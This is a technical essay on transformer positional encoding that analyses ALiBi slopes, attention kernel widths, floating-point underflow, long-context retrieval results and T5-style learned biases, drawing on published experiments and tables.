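When a model adds position vectors to its embeddings, the first-layer attention score is (e_i + p_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (e_j + p_j), before scaling and normalisation. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expands this into four terms, two of which mix content with position. All four vary with the key, so none cancels in the softmax. For GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, each mixed term needs a table of some 51 million entries per head, on top of the tables for token pairs and position pairs. In a first-layer ALiBi head, the mixed terms are zero and the position-pair table reduces to the slope.

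Elhage and colleagues avoided part of this problem in the small models they trained for their 2021 framework. In every layer, they added sinusoidal position vectors to a copy of the residual stream before multiplying it by W_Q and W_K. They computed the values from the residual stream without those vectors, so no head could copy a position vector to another token, and the OV circuit acted only on what earlier components had written. The queries and keys still contained both content and position, so the score still had four terms. ALiBi and the T5 bias also keep position vectors out of the residual stream, but their position term is separate from W_Q and W_K.

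*Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* derives the score under rotary encoding as x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K x_j, where the rotation R depends on the distance. The QK circuit is therefore a different matrix at each distance, and a first-layer head needs a separate token table for each distance. According to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, positional information that is absent from the residual stream then affects the scores, though methods for tracing scores back to features can be extended to allow for this. The key bias vector also no longer cancels if the model rotates it with the rest of the key. Its product with the query's bias vector, b_Qᵀ R b_K, depends only on distance, so a rotary model with both vectors has a small additive position bias in addition to the terms that mix position and content.

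## How far does a slope force a head to look nearby?

The width of an ALiBi head's positional kernel depends only on its slope and on how many tokens the query can attend to. Suppose the query comes late enough in a text that the start no longer matters. With equal content scores, the weight on the token at distance d is

κ(d) = (1 − e^(−m)) e^(−md).

The mean distance under these weights is 1/(e^m − 1) tokens. The effective token count is (1 + e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m)), or coth(m/2). For small slopes, the mean distance is about 1/m − 1/2 and the effective token count is about 2/m, so halving a slope roughly doubles the width of the kernel.

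| Slope | Weight on current token | Mean distance | Effective token count | Nearest tokens holding 90% | Nearest tokens holding 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 39.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1/16 | 6.1% | 15.5 | 32 | 37 | 74 |
| 1/256 | 0.4% | 255.5 | 512 | 590 | 1,179 |

Kernels are narrower early in a text because there are fewer tokens to attend to. With N tokens available, the effective token count is coth(m/2) × tanh(mN/2). For the gentlest slope, 1/256, this gives 99 over the first 100 tokens and 390 over the first 512, so that head's decay becomes visible only over several hundred tokens.

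Wolfson and Wagner (2026), in *Positional LSH*, give another way to picture these widths. They show that ALiBi's position factor e^(−md) is exactly an average of random block masks. To draw one mask, pick a block length b from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1/m, then cut the text into consecutive blocks of that length, starting at a random offset. Tokens may attend freely within their own block and not at all outside it. Two tokens at distance d share a block with probability 1 − d/b if b is greater than d, and never otherwise. Averaging over b gives

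∫ m² b e^(−mb) (1 − d/b) db = e^(−md),

where the integral runs from d to infinity. The blocks average 2/m tokens, or 4, 32 and 512 for the slopes in the table, which is very nearly the effective token count. The averaging happens before the softmax divides by its total, so an ALiBi head does not simply average the outputs of several windowed heads.

Wolfson and Wagner also trained models with a few sampled masks in place of the exact bias. For the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, trained from scratch on 8,000-token texts, perplexity was 18.92 with ALiBi, 19.05 with 20 masks and 19.22 with only one. Fixed blocks of 512 tokens gave 19.79. This suggests that the exact exponential shape matters less than having windows of roughly the right sizes. The gap between ALiBi and the masks was wider when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a larger model originally trained with rotary encoding. Perplexity was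 6.50 with ALiBi, 6.70 with ten masks and 6.96 with one. The original model did better than all of these, at 6.35.

### When content can override distance

In a trained head, content scores differ between tokens. By the log-odds formula, a token at distance d gets more attention than the current token only if its content score is higher by more than md.

Beating the current token is not the same as dominating the pattern, since all the other tokens take a share too. Suppose one token has a content lead over all the rest, which have equal scores. To get half of the head's attention in a long text, it needs a lead of about

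md + log(1 / (1 − e^(−m))).

The second term measures the combined weight of the competing tokens. It is 0.9 for slope 1/2, 2.8 for slope 1/16 and 5.5 for slope 1/256.

| Slope | Lead to beat the current token at distance 10 / 100 / 1,000 | Lead to get half the attention at distance 10 / 100 / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 / 50 / 500 | 5.9 / 50.9 / 500.9 |
| 1/16 | 0.6 / 6.3 / 62.5 | 3.4 / 9.1 / 65.3 |
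| 1/256 | 0.04 / 0.4 / 3.9 | 5.6 / 5.9 / 9.5 |

A token ten positions back needs nearly as large a lead in the gentlest head as in the steep one. In the steep head, the lead has to offset a penalty of 5. In the gentle head, the penalty is almost zero, but the token competes with hundreds of others. At 1,000 tokens back, the lead it needs rises to only 9.5 in the gentle head, compared with more than 500 in the steep one.

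Whether a head can produce such leads depends on its weights. In a model with LayerNorm, the vectors that enter W_Q and W_K have limited length, so a trained head's content scores have a finite range. Let R be the largest possible difference between two content scores for the same query. As shown in the previous section, the attention weight is the kernel times the ratio of exp(s_ij) to an average of such factors. This ratio lies between e^(−R) and e^R, so the attention weight is between e^(−R) and e^R times the kernel's value. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for ALiBi with bounded weights, but leaves the constants unspecified.

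The bound is tighter for steeper slopes. With R = 10, a head with slope 1/2 must put at least 99% of its attention on the nearest 30 tokens, whatever the text. For slope 1/16, that range grows to the nearest 234 tokens, and for slope 1/256, to the nearest 3,737. BLOOM was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Over that length, the penalty in its heads with the smallest slope reaches only 8, so a content lead of 10 could overcome it anywhere in the text.

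Heads with slopes like 1/2 are therefore forced to attend locally. Heads with the shallowest slopes favour nearby tokens, but an ordinary content score can redirect their attention farther away. The change between the two is gradual, and where it happens depends on R. If R were 10 in every head of BLOOM-560M, the five steepest of the 16 heads in each layer would be certain to keep at least 99% of their attention within the nearest 100 tokens. An analyst has to measure R from real queries and keys, and it can be large if a head gives one token, such as the first, a much higher content score than the others.

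A narrow attention pattern in a head with a gentle slope must therefore come from the head's content scores. With a slope of 1/256, the bias alone would give the current token only 0.4% more weight than the one before it. If such a head attends almost entirely to the previous token, the slope explains practically none of that pattern.

The T5 bias offers no comparable guarantee for long texts. If one token's content score exceeds another's by more than the difference between the largest and smallest of a head's 32 learned biases, it gets more attention at any distance. The combined weight of the tokens in the last bucket also keeps growing as the text gets longer.

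Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Wavelet-Based Positional Representation for Long Context*, trained a 16-layer ALiBi model with 8 heads per layer on 512-token pieces of Wikipedia articles. They then ran it on 1,012 tokens and marked every attention weight of at least 0.001. As expected, the band of marked weights widened as the slope decreased, and they conclude that ALiBi behaves like windowed attention with a different window size in each head. If all content scores were equal, the band would reach back 11 tokens for slope 1/2, 65 for slope 1/16 and about 350 for slope 1/256.

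Under equal content scores, the weights below the 0.001 cutoff add up to about 0.3% of the attention for slope 1/2, but roughly a quarter for slope 1/256. The head with the gentlest slope therefore attends further than a map with this cutoff suggests. Oka and colleagues argue that ALiBi's restricted windows keep the model from capturing distant dependencies. Their own method, which kept attending to particular tokens at any distance, had a lower perplexity at 2,512 tokens (17.99 against 18.41). The difference fits their argument, but it is small, and the two methods differ in more than their range.

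### When distant weights become exactly zero

In exact arithmetic, an ALiBi penalty never reduces a weight to zero. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and Schröder and colleagues examined how this affects steep heads. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit in a row before exponentiating, to prevent overflow. A token whose logit is far below that maximum then gets the exponential of a large negative number. If the result is too small for the format, it underflows and the computer stores zero. According to the paper, underflow begins at a difference of about −92.19 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, and −103.28 in the 32-bit format fp32.

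Schröder and colleagues define a head's blindness distance as the distance at which the penalty alone reaches the threshold. For a 16-head model such as BLOOM-560M, they give 124 tokens for the steepest head and 22,358 for the gentlest. These figures match a threshold of −87.34, which the paper lists for both formats as the point where numbers become denormalised (stored with fewer significant digits). The stated bf16 threshold of −92.19 would instead give about 130 and 23,600. The paper's estimate that 36.6% of the entries are blind at token 2,048 also fits −87.34, since −92.19 would give about 35.6%. The roughly 5% difference in distance has little effect on the argument, but anyone calculating exact cutoffs should use the threshold for their own hardware and format.

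A head effectively stops attending to distant tokens long before it becomes blind to them. With equal content scores, the steepest head in BLOOM-560M puts 99% of its attention on the nearest 7 tokens. At 124 tokens, a key's weight relative to the current token is about 10^(−38). Replacing that weight with zero has no measurable effect on the output, but the code still spends time calculating it. In a 2,048-token text, 88.3% of this head's query-key pairs lie beyond the 124-token cutoff.

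Schröder and colleagues measured underflow in BLOOM-560M, Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-7B on 32,000 English documents of up to 8,192 tokens. The share of zero weights in each head, averaged over layers, closely resembled the curve they had calculated for equal content scores. This is indirect evidence that content scores are not often comparable to the threshold of about 90, because the measured curve should otherwise have looked quite different.

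Perplexity in all three models rose slowly with length, then spiked from about 1.5 times the training length. The spikes can't establish how zero attention weights affect the models, because the shape of the perplexity curve had no apparent relation to the share of zero weights and the models had never trained on sequences that long.

Schröder and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models could retrieve a specific piece of text. In the passkey test, the prompt contains a password stated twice, then repetitive filler, then a request for the password. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the password appears once inside a real document. They measured accuracy at increasing distances and reported the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect, separately for distances up to 2,048 tokens and distances from 2,048 to 4,096.

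| Model | Passkey, up to 2,048 | Passkey, beyond | Needle, up to 2,048 | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

All three models retrieve passkeys far beyond the range of their heads with steep slopes, so other heads or several layers together must carry the information. Comparing the models reveals little about the effect of slopes, because they also differ in size and training data, and MPT's code clips the bias.

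### Models trained with other slopes

Schröder and colleagues then trained models with 148 million parameters, 30 layers and 9 heads per layer on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with a context length of 2,048 tokens. They trained each version three times from different starting weights. They chose the slopes by blindness distance. In the "Steep" version, the distances range from 128 to 512 tokens, so every head goes blind within the training length. In "Safe", they range from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so no head does. In "Wide", the blindness distance doubles from one head to the next, from 16 to 4,096 tokens. Dividing 87.34 by each distance gives the slope, which determines the kernel width given below.

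| Version | Slopes | Effective token counts | Passkey, up to 2,048 / beyond | Needle, up to 2,048 / beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.68 to 0.17 | 3 to 12 | 0.84 / 0.09 | 0.44 / 0.02 |
| Safe | 0.043 to 0.021 | 47 to 94 | 0.98 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.02 |
| Wide | 5.5 to 0.021 | 1 to 94 | 0.75 / 0.08 | 0.45 / 0.01 |
| Default ALiBi | 0.71 to 0.0039 | 3 to 512 | 0.93 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.20 |
| Rotary encoding | none | none | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.28 / 0.00 |

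Safe was best at passkeys, but beyond the training length it led the default by only 0.09, about one standard deviation between runs. Default ALiBi was clearly best at needles, both within the training length and beyond it. It also had the lowest validation loss of the four ALiBi versions, at 2.846, compared with 2.853 for Wide, 2.876 for Safe and 2.994 for Steep. Rotary encoding had a slightly lower loss, at 2.842. Differences on standard benchmarks were minor, with the default leading on common-sense questions, Wide on question answering and rotary encoding on language tasks.

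Even the Steep models, whose widest kernel has an effective count of only 12 tokens, retrieved most passkeys at distances of up to 2,048 tokens. This suggests that they relay information through the layers.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of blindness, because changing the slopes also changes the kernels. Safe avoids blindness within the training length, but it has no narrow or very wide heads. Three of the default model's nine heads have wider kernels than any in Safe, with effective counts of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

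In a better test of underflow, Schröder and colleagues kept the default slopes but clamped the penalty so that it could not go below −87. This prevents the bias from causing underflow and leaves the rest of the kernel essentially unchanged. The clamped models scored 0.87 and 0.08 on passkeys and 0.65 and 0.17 on needles, no better than the default. These averages are rough because one of the three runs was much worse than the others, but they give no sign that replacing tiny weights with zeros had hurt the model. Schröder and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that underflow may matter more in training, because a zero weight, unlike a tiny one, passes back no gradient.

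They also trained models with a third set of blindness distances, which doubled steadily from 32 tokens, and models that kept the content score between -50 and 50. Several versions combined these changes. Among the models with linear penalties, needle scores within the training length fell into two groups by slope. The four versions with default slopes scored between 0.61 and 0.68, with or without clamping and capping. The seven versions with other slopes scored between 0.44 and 0.50, and none of them had a kernel with an effective count above about 190 tokens. This fits Schröder and colleagues' explanation that heads with very gentle slopes serve as retrieval heads, and that their weak position signal is useful well before any head goes blind.

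Another version gave every head a wide kernel by replacing the distance d with log(d + 1) and keeping the default slopes. Even its steepest head has a penalty of only 5.4 at a distance of 2,047 tokens, so a modest content lead can overcome it anywhere and no head is local by construction. This version scored 0.77 on passkeys beyond the training length, compared with the default's 0.08, but only 0.41 and 0.03 on needles. Needles are harder to pick out because they sit in a real document, while passkeys sit in repetitive filler with few plausible rivals. Retrieving needles may therefore depend on having local heads as well as wide ones, though three small models per version are not enough to settle this.

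### Rescaling the slopes of a finished model

ALiBi's slopes can change after training without any change to W_Q or W_K. In *Position Interpolation Improves ALiBi Extrapolation*, Al-Khateeb, Dey and colleagues (2023) reduced the slopes in BTLM-3B and MPT-7B to help them process longer texts. When an input has L′ tokens and the longest training input had L, they multiply every slope by L/L′. Inputs of L tokens or fewer keep the original slopes. For a text twice the training length, each slope is halved, so a key can be twice as far away for the same penalty. The largest penalty in the text is then the same as in training.

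With the original slopes, the versions of the two models trained on 8,000-token sequences kept their low perplexity only up to 9,000 or 10,000 tokens. Rescaling the slopes extended this to at least 16,000 tokens on ten mathematical documents. For the versions trained on 2,000-token sequences, it extended the limit from about 2,500 or 3,000 tokens to about 4,000. Rescaling also improved BTLM's summaries of long documents, raising its score for overlap with human-written summaries from 7.3 to 16.6 on a set of meeting transcripts and from 8.1 to 14.7 on government reports. BTLM became much better at recalling the first topic of a long conversation. It also got better at finding a particular number in a long document, but its accuracy on this task still fell as the documents grew.

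The rescaling is also an experiment on locality. Halving the slopes changes even BTLM's steepest head. With equal content scores, the weight on the current token falls from 57% to 34%, and the mean distance rises from 0.8 to 1.9 tokens. The model evidently still works after this change, so its local heads do not seem to depend on the exact kernels they trained with. But Al-Khateeb and colleagues rescaled all the heads together and only on long inputs, so their gains could come entirely from the heads with gentle slopes, while the steep ones did slightly worse. Changing one head's slope at a time would separate these effects. The intervention would be unusually clean because, in that head's own layer, it changes the position bias without changing any content scores.

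### How stacked layers extend a local head's reach

A head that attends only to nearby tokens can still bring in distant information, because it copies from their residual streams, which contain what earlier layers wrote. Suppose a head with a gentle slope in layer 3 copies something from 500 tokens back, and a head with a steep slope in layer 4 attends to the token that received it. The steep head can then copy that distant information even though its attention pattern is local. Even in a model with only local heads, successive layers can carry information farther than any one head reaches.

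*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this effect in ALiBi, compared it with windowed attention, where each token can attend only to the latest w tokens. The theoretical reach of a windowed model is about w tokens times the number of layers. Chi and colleagues also measured the reach that models actually used. They took the gradient of the next-token prediction with respect to each input embedding, which indicates how much a small change in that embedding would affect the prediction. They then counted back from the end of the text until they had covered 99% of the total gradient magnitude.

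The models had 12 layers and were trained on sequences of 512 tokens. With a window of 100 tokens, the theoretical reach is 1,200 tokens, but the measured reach was under 512. Windows of 120, 160 and 320 tokens gave measured reaches of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens, against theoretical values of 1,440, 1,920 and 3,840. Stacking layers therefore extended the reach to around five or six windows, short of the theoretical twelve.

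The standard ALiBi model needed the whole 2,048-token text to cover 99% of the gradient. Multiplying all its slopes by eight cut this to 768 tokens. However, a gradient can spread over many tokens that have little effect on the result. Chi and colleagues also removed old tokens altogether. Keeping only the latest 2,048 tokens in memory barely changed perplexity on 4,096-token texts from scientific papers (5.59, against 5.58 with the full text), so ALiBi gained almost nothing from text more than 2,048 tokens back.

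Relaying information also did not fully make up for narrow attention. Chi and colleagues trained models with the same slope in every head and tested them on scientific papers at the training length. Perplexity was 9.45 with slope 1, 6.65 with 1/4, 5.85 with 1/16, 5.60 with 1/64 and 5.70 with 1/256, compared with 5.57 for the usual mixture of slopes. Strictly local heads made perplexity much worse, while a slope of 1/64 in every head did almost as well as the mixture. On longer texts, however, perplexity rose above 25 in the models with slopes of 1/64 and 1/256, while it stayed below 6 with the mixture.

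Wu and colleagues work out how reach should grow with depth in a simplified model that has one head per layer and no MLPs or residual connections. With equal content scores, each layer moves back a random number of tokens drawn from the kernel, so T layers move back by the sum of T such steps. The share of the final vector that comes from a token at distance d is then

C(T − 1 + d, d) × (1 − e^(−m))^T × e^(−md),

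where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The penalty favours small d, but there are many more ways to divide a large distance into T steps than a small one. The result has its peak at about (T − 1)/(e^m − 1) tokens and a mean of T/(e^m − 1), which is the number of layers times the mean distance of one layer. Wu and colleagues prove that the same shape holds up to constant factors when content scores vary within bounds.

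For slope 1 and 12 layers, the mean total distance is only 7 tokens, which is consistent with the poor perplexity Chi and colleagues found. For slope 1/2 and 24 layers, it is 37 tokens, although each layer alone averages 1.5. In a text shorter than that, the steps cannot go back past the first token, and much of the total weight falls on that token. Wu and colleagues observed a corresponding trend in small trained networks, where adding layers shifted the preference towards early tokens. ALiBi's decay partly offset this shift, more strongly than rotary encoding did.

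Real transformers also have a residual stream, which carries a token's own vector forward alongside whatever the heads add. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that effective reach therefore stays on the order of a single window however many layers there are, because information is diluted at each step and the residual path makes distant contributions decay exponentially. The measurements of five or six windows are consistent with this, since "on the order of" allows for a constant factor. All of those models had 12 layers, so the measurements cannot show whether reach keeps growing with depth.

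*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes the residual path in the calculation and lets its strength vary by layer. The paper compares each token's predicted influence with its measured influence in trained ALiBi and rotary models, over 30 combinations of model and dataset. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of the predicted influence would have to move, and how far, to match the measurement. The average error was 0.62 with attention patterns alone, 0.60 with a residual path of fixed strength, and 0.09 with a strength that adapts to each layer. The predicted influence was broad and often U-shaped, highest near the beginning and end of the text. The attention-only formula for ALiBi would instead put a single peak some way back from the query. An analyst can therefore calculate a single head's kernel from its slope, but estimating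 the reach of a whole stack requires measuring how much each layer adds to the residual stream.

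## Do heads with different biases take on different jobs?

In a transformer without position biases, the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. Swapping all the weights of two heads leaves the layer's output unchanged, so each head's eventual job depends on chance. ALiBi removes this symmetry by giving each head its own slope. If slopes shape what heads learn, heads with the same slope should do similar work in every training run. A head that links verbs to their subjects, usually a few words back, might have a steep slope, while a head that links pronouns to names in earlier sentences might have a gentler one.

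In ALiBi, evidence that heads with different biases do different jobs has to come from the content scores, which training shapes. The slopes are not evidence, because ALiBi's designers chose them. In T5, training sets the position biases too, so their values are also some evidence of what the heads do.

### Mixed slopes and human reading times

The main study of this question in ALiBi is an early one that used very small models. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) tested ALiBi as a rough model of human memory. Psycholinguists often predict how long a reader spends on a word from its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the word in context. A transformer can use its whole context, whereas human memory fades, so a recency bias might make the model's surprisal values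 fit reading times better.

The models had two layers with four heads each, and the mixed-slope version used the standard ALiBi slopes for four heads (1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256). Clark and colleagues trained them on about 2.1 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. (The paper gives the total as 2,097,152, which is the size of one of its 1,000 batches.) The baseline had the same design but used rotary encoding. They fitted regressions to six collections of English reading times, using word length, word frequency and similar predictors, and measured how much the log-likelihood of held-out reading times rose when they added surprisal. A larger rise means a better fit.

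| Position scheme | Bias present in training | Bias added to the finished baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary baseline, no bias | 2,149 | – |
| ALiBi, mixed slopes | 2,553 | 2,088 |
| ALiBi, all slopes 1/256 | 2,129 | 2,141 |
| ALiBi, all slopes 1/64 | 2,156 | 2,138 |
| ALiBi, all slopes 1/16 | 2,146 | 2,102 |
| ALiBi, all slopes 1/4 | 2,277 | 2,076 |
| ALiBi, all slopes 1 | 2,288 | 1,951 |
| ALiBi, all slopes 4 | 2,136 | 1,774 |
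| ALiBi, all slopes 16 | 2,047 | 1,756 |

Training with mixed slopes improved the fit by 404 over the baseline, a statistically significant difference, and no uniform slope improved it nearly as much. Adding a bias to the already trained baseline always made the fit worse, so the benefit depends on the weights adapting to the bias during training.

A mixture of wide and narrow heads therefore helped this model, but that does not mean that each head learned a distinct job. The mixture may have just made a better language model. The mixed-slope model also had a lower perplexity than the baseline, and across the other models in the study, lower perplexity went with a better fit to reading times. About 62% of the gain in fit came from one collection, in which 14 people read a novel, while the fit to a collection of newspaper editorials hardly changed.

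Later work has not reproduced the gain reliably. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, which Clark co-wrote, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two- and four-layer models on three datasets, with three runs of each. ALiBi beat the plain transformer in two of the three four-layer settings and lost in all the two-layer ones, and none of its gains was statistically significant. One of the losing settings was close to the original experiment, with two layers and 2 billion tokens of the Pile. However, the new models used a different base design and trained for ten passes through the data, and the regressions were more conservative, so several things could explain the change. A method whose penalty depends on the tokens in between gave a better fit in every setting, but its difference from ALiBi was not significant either.

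Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, gave every head the same decay, applied to the attention weights after the softmax. Over ten paired runs, the decay made the models better at predicting text, as long as it spared the most recent three to seven words, but their surprisal fitted reading times less well. Better prediction does not always bring a better fit, so perplexity may not fully explain the earlier result. Thamma and Heilbron point out that ALiBi has no single rate of forgetting to compare with human memory, because its bias differs from head to head.

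### What a head's slope alone would predict

Clark and colleagues also examined the attention patterns of the mixed-slope model's eight heads. From ten English stories annotated to show which words depend on which, they collected 2,804 first-argument links (such as a verb and its subject), 315 second-argument links (such as a verb and its direct object), and 1,428 coreference links (such as a pronoun and the name it refers to). They counted only links that pointed backwards, because the causal mask hides later words. English objects usually follow their verbs, which probably explains why there were so few second-argument links.

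For each head and each kind of link, Clark and colleagues averaged the attention weight from the later word to the earlier one. On both kinds of argument link, heads with steeper slopes had higher averages. On coreference links, the heads with slopes 1/4 and 1/16 had similar averages in the first layer, and the head with slope 1/16 had the highest average in the second. They concluded that varied slopes help a model reach relevant words at different distances.

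But these attention weights include the position bias. A head with a steep bias puts much of its attention on the nearest tokens whatever they are, so it would score well on short links even if it had learned nothing about subjects and objects.

A kernel-only baseline shows how much of the pattern to expect from the slopes. It replaces each measured attention weight with the weight that the head's positional kernel gives to that distance, then takes the same average:

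predicted attention in head h = (1/|D|) Σ κ_h(i − j),

where the sum runs over every link in the set D, from a later word at i to an earlier word at j. Late in a text, the four kernels give these weights:

| Distance | Slope 1/4 | Slope 1/16 | Slope 1/64 | Slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
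| 50 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 150 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With equal content scores, the head with slope 1/4 gives more attention than the other three to each token up to 6 places back. The head with slope 1/16 gives the most from 7 to 29 places back, the one with slope 1/64 from 30 to 117, and the one with slope 1/256 beyond that. Argument links tend to be short and coreference links longer, so the position biases alone predict roughly what Clark and colleagues found.

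They do not report the distances of the links, which the exact baseline requires. But an invented example shows how easily that baseline could match the first layer. If a quarter of the coreference links spanned 3 tokens and the rest spanned 20, the kernels would give averages of 2.7% for slope 1/4, 2.6% for 1/16, 1.2% for 1/64 and 0.4% for 1/256, so the two steepest heads would again look alike.

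The kernel alone does not explain why the coreference averages differed between the layers, with the 1/16 head moving ahead of the others in the second. Both layers have the same four slopes and are measured on the same links, so the kernel-only baseline predicts identical averages. The difference must come from the content scores. The head may have learned something about coreference, or only something much more general, such as a preference for nouns.

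### How to isolate what a head has learned

Content scores are a better measure than attention weights here because they leave out the position bias. Take a pronoun at position i, the name it refers to at j, and some other word at k. In an ALiBi head, rearranging the log-odds formula gives

s_ij − s_ik = log(A_ij / A_ik) + m(k − j),

so an analyst can recover the difference in content scores even from saved attention weights. A head that tracks coreference should score the right name above other nouns that the same pronoun could attend to. The comparison words should be nouns because a head that favours all nouns would otherwise seem to be good at coreference, and at finding subjects too.

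In the first layer, the content score depends only on the two tokens, so even a clear preference for the right name would reflect only an association between tokens. A head could score women's names highly for "she", but it could not use the names' roles in the sentence to choose between two of them.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) used a related method that does not require a separate position term. It studied GPT-style models trained on text from artificial grammars, where the true structure of every sentence is known. For each head, it computed the average attention at each distance and subtracted this from the individual weights. The remaining attention fell mostly on tokens that end a grammatical unit, and dropped sharply one token to either side. Before the subtraction, attention depended most strongly on distance, and this dependence varied between heads and layers. Heads can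 therefore differ in how their attention depends on distance even without ALiBi's slopes.

Subtracting an observed average also removes any effect of content that correlates with distance. For example, if subjects usually stand three words before their verbs, a head that attends from verbs to their subjects will have a high average at distance 3, and subtracting that average will remove part of the head's attention to subjects. ALiBi's kernel does not have this problem, because it is computed from the slope, not from observed attention.

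Connecting learned preferences to slopes would also require several training runs. Clark and colleagues trained one model per setting, so a preference that appears in the head with slope 1/16 might be there by chance. If it appeared at the same slope across runs, the slope would be the likely cause. Training with a different set of slopes would show whether the preference moves to the nearest available width. Reordering the same slopes would not add much, since the heads are otherwise interchangeable.

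None of these measurements would show that the model relies on a head for a particular job. Testing that requires an intervention, such as replacing the head's attention pattern with its kernel, which removes the effect of the content scores but keeps that of the position bias. If the model still predicted words that depend on coreference about as well as before, the head's slope would account for most of the head's contribution to those predictions.

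Gu and colleagues ablated heads in models with several position schemes, including ALiBi and a relative bias. In an eight-layer rotary model, removing a single head in the first layer caused a large drop in accuracy on one of their tasks, while removing any head in the later layers had a negligible effect. With ALiBi and the relative bias, the effects were scattered over many heads. This makes it unlikely that one slope handles all the positional processing, but the results are not grouped by slope, so they cannot show whether heads with steep slopes contribute differently from heads with gentle ones.

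No published study appears to have ablated heads in groups by slope, although the test would be simple to run. In the nearest result, *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found that, among BLOOM heads left frozen during a repair, those with steeper slopes were more sensitive to changes in the residual stream. Schröder and colleagues' retrained models, including the Steep and Safe versions, show that the choice of slopes affects retrieval, but the scores are for whole models, not individual heads.

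There also appears to be no study of head roles in MPT or Falcon-RW. Recent comparisons between model families have focused on rotary encoding. For example, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) looks for heads that copy needed text from far back in the context, but its four models were chosen to cover a range of rotary settings. The same procedure on MPT could test the suggestion by Schröder and colleagues that the ALiBi heads with the gentlest slopes do this copying.

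### Learned biases in T5-style models

The shape of a learned bias is evidence of what was useful during training. Softmax cancels any constant added to all of a head's bias entries, so only the differences between those entries affect attention, and comparing raw values between heads would be meaningless.

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, avoided this problem by applying softmax to each head's biases before plotting them. Their models translate short commands, such as "turn left twice", into sequences of actions. In the hardest version of the task, the training data contains "jump" only on its own, and the model has to translate longer commands that include it. A plain transformer got 3.4% of these right. With a learned gate on the attention output it got 17.2%, and adding a T5-style bias as well raised this to 43.0%.

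This bias is simpler than T5's. Every distance has its own value up to a cap of 2, 4 or 6 tokens, and all longer distances on the same side share one value. Each layer has its own set of values. Chaabouni and colleagues plotted the biases from their best run, which had an accuracy of about 60%. They list 14 of its 64 self-attention heads, 6 in the encoder and 8 in the decoder, as focused mainly on particular relative positions. Most of these focus on a position within the cap, while some heads strongly favour distant tokens. A learned bias can peak one or three places back, whereas ALiBi's is always highest at the current token.

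Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that being able to attend to more distant positions may explain why this model did better than one with a fixed window, which got 33.6%. The evidence is weak, since both averages have a standard error of 9.5 points. The plots also come from one run that they selected for its accuracy, and they did not remove any heads to see which mattered. The underlying transformer also adds position vectors to its embeddings, so the learned biases may not be the heads' only source of information about position.

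The plots can also understate how far a head attends. Softmax over the entries counts each entry once, but the last entry applies to every token at or beyond the cap. Suppose a decoder head has a cap of 6 and equal biases for all seven entries (distances 0 to 5, and 6 or more). The plot would show about 14% for each entry. For a query with 40 tokens available, 34 fall under the last entry, and with equal content scores they would get 85% of the attention. The positional kernel gives the correct figure because it counts every token.

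Chi and colleagues plotted the biases of two Flan-T5-XL heads. Head 1 favours nearby tokens, and head 27 suppresses them in favour of distant ones. The plots show the bias for every key in a 15,000-token input, with the query at position 7,500. Both curves are almost entirely flat, because nearly all the keys fall in T5's last bucket on one side of the query or the other. "Distant" here means more than about 90 tokens from the query, and a head's choice among the thousands of tokens at that range depends entirely on the content scores.

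T5 shares its biases across layers, so each plot describes a set of heads, one per layer. If a plot shows a strong preference for nearby tokens, those tokens are probably useful to many heads in the set, but the plot doesn't show which heads rely on them.

Chi and colleagues suggest that head 27's bias may contribute to a common problem: language models often answer questions less accurately when the relevant document is in the middle of a long input. A head that ignores nearby tokens could spread its attention over the long stretches of text on both sides of such a document, leaving less for the document itself. To counter this, they sharpened the softmax throughout the model. With 30 documents, this raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points when the answer was in the first document, by 6.0 when it was in the tenth and by 0.9 when it was in the last. The pattern fits their explanation,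 but they changed every head at once, so the gain may have nothing to do with head 27.

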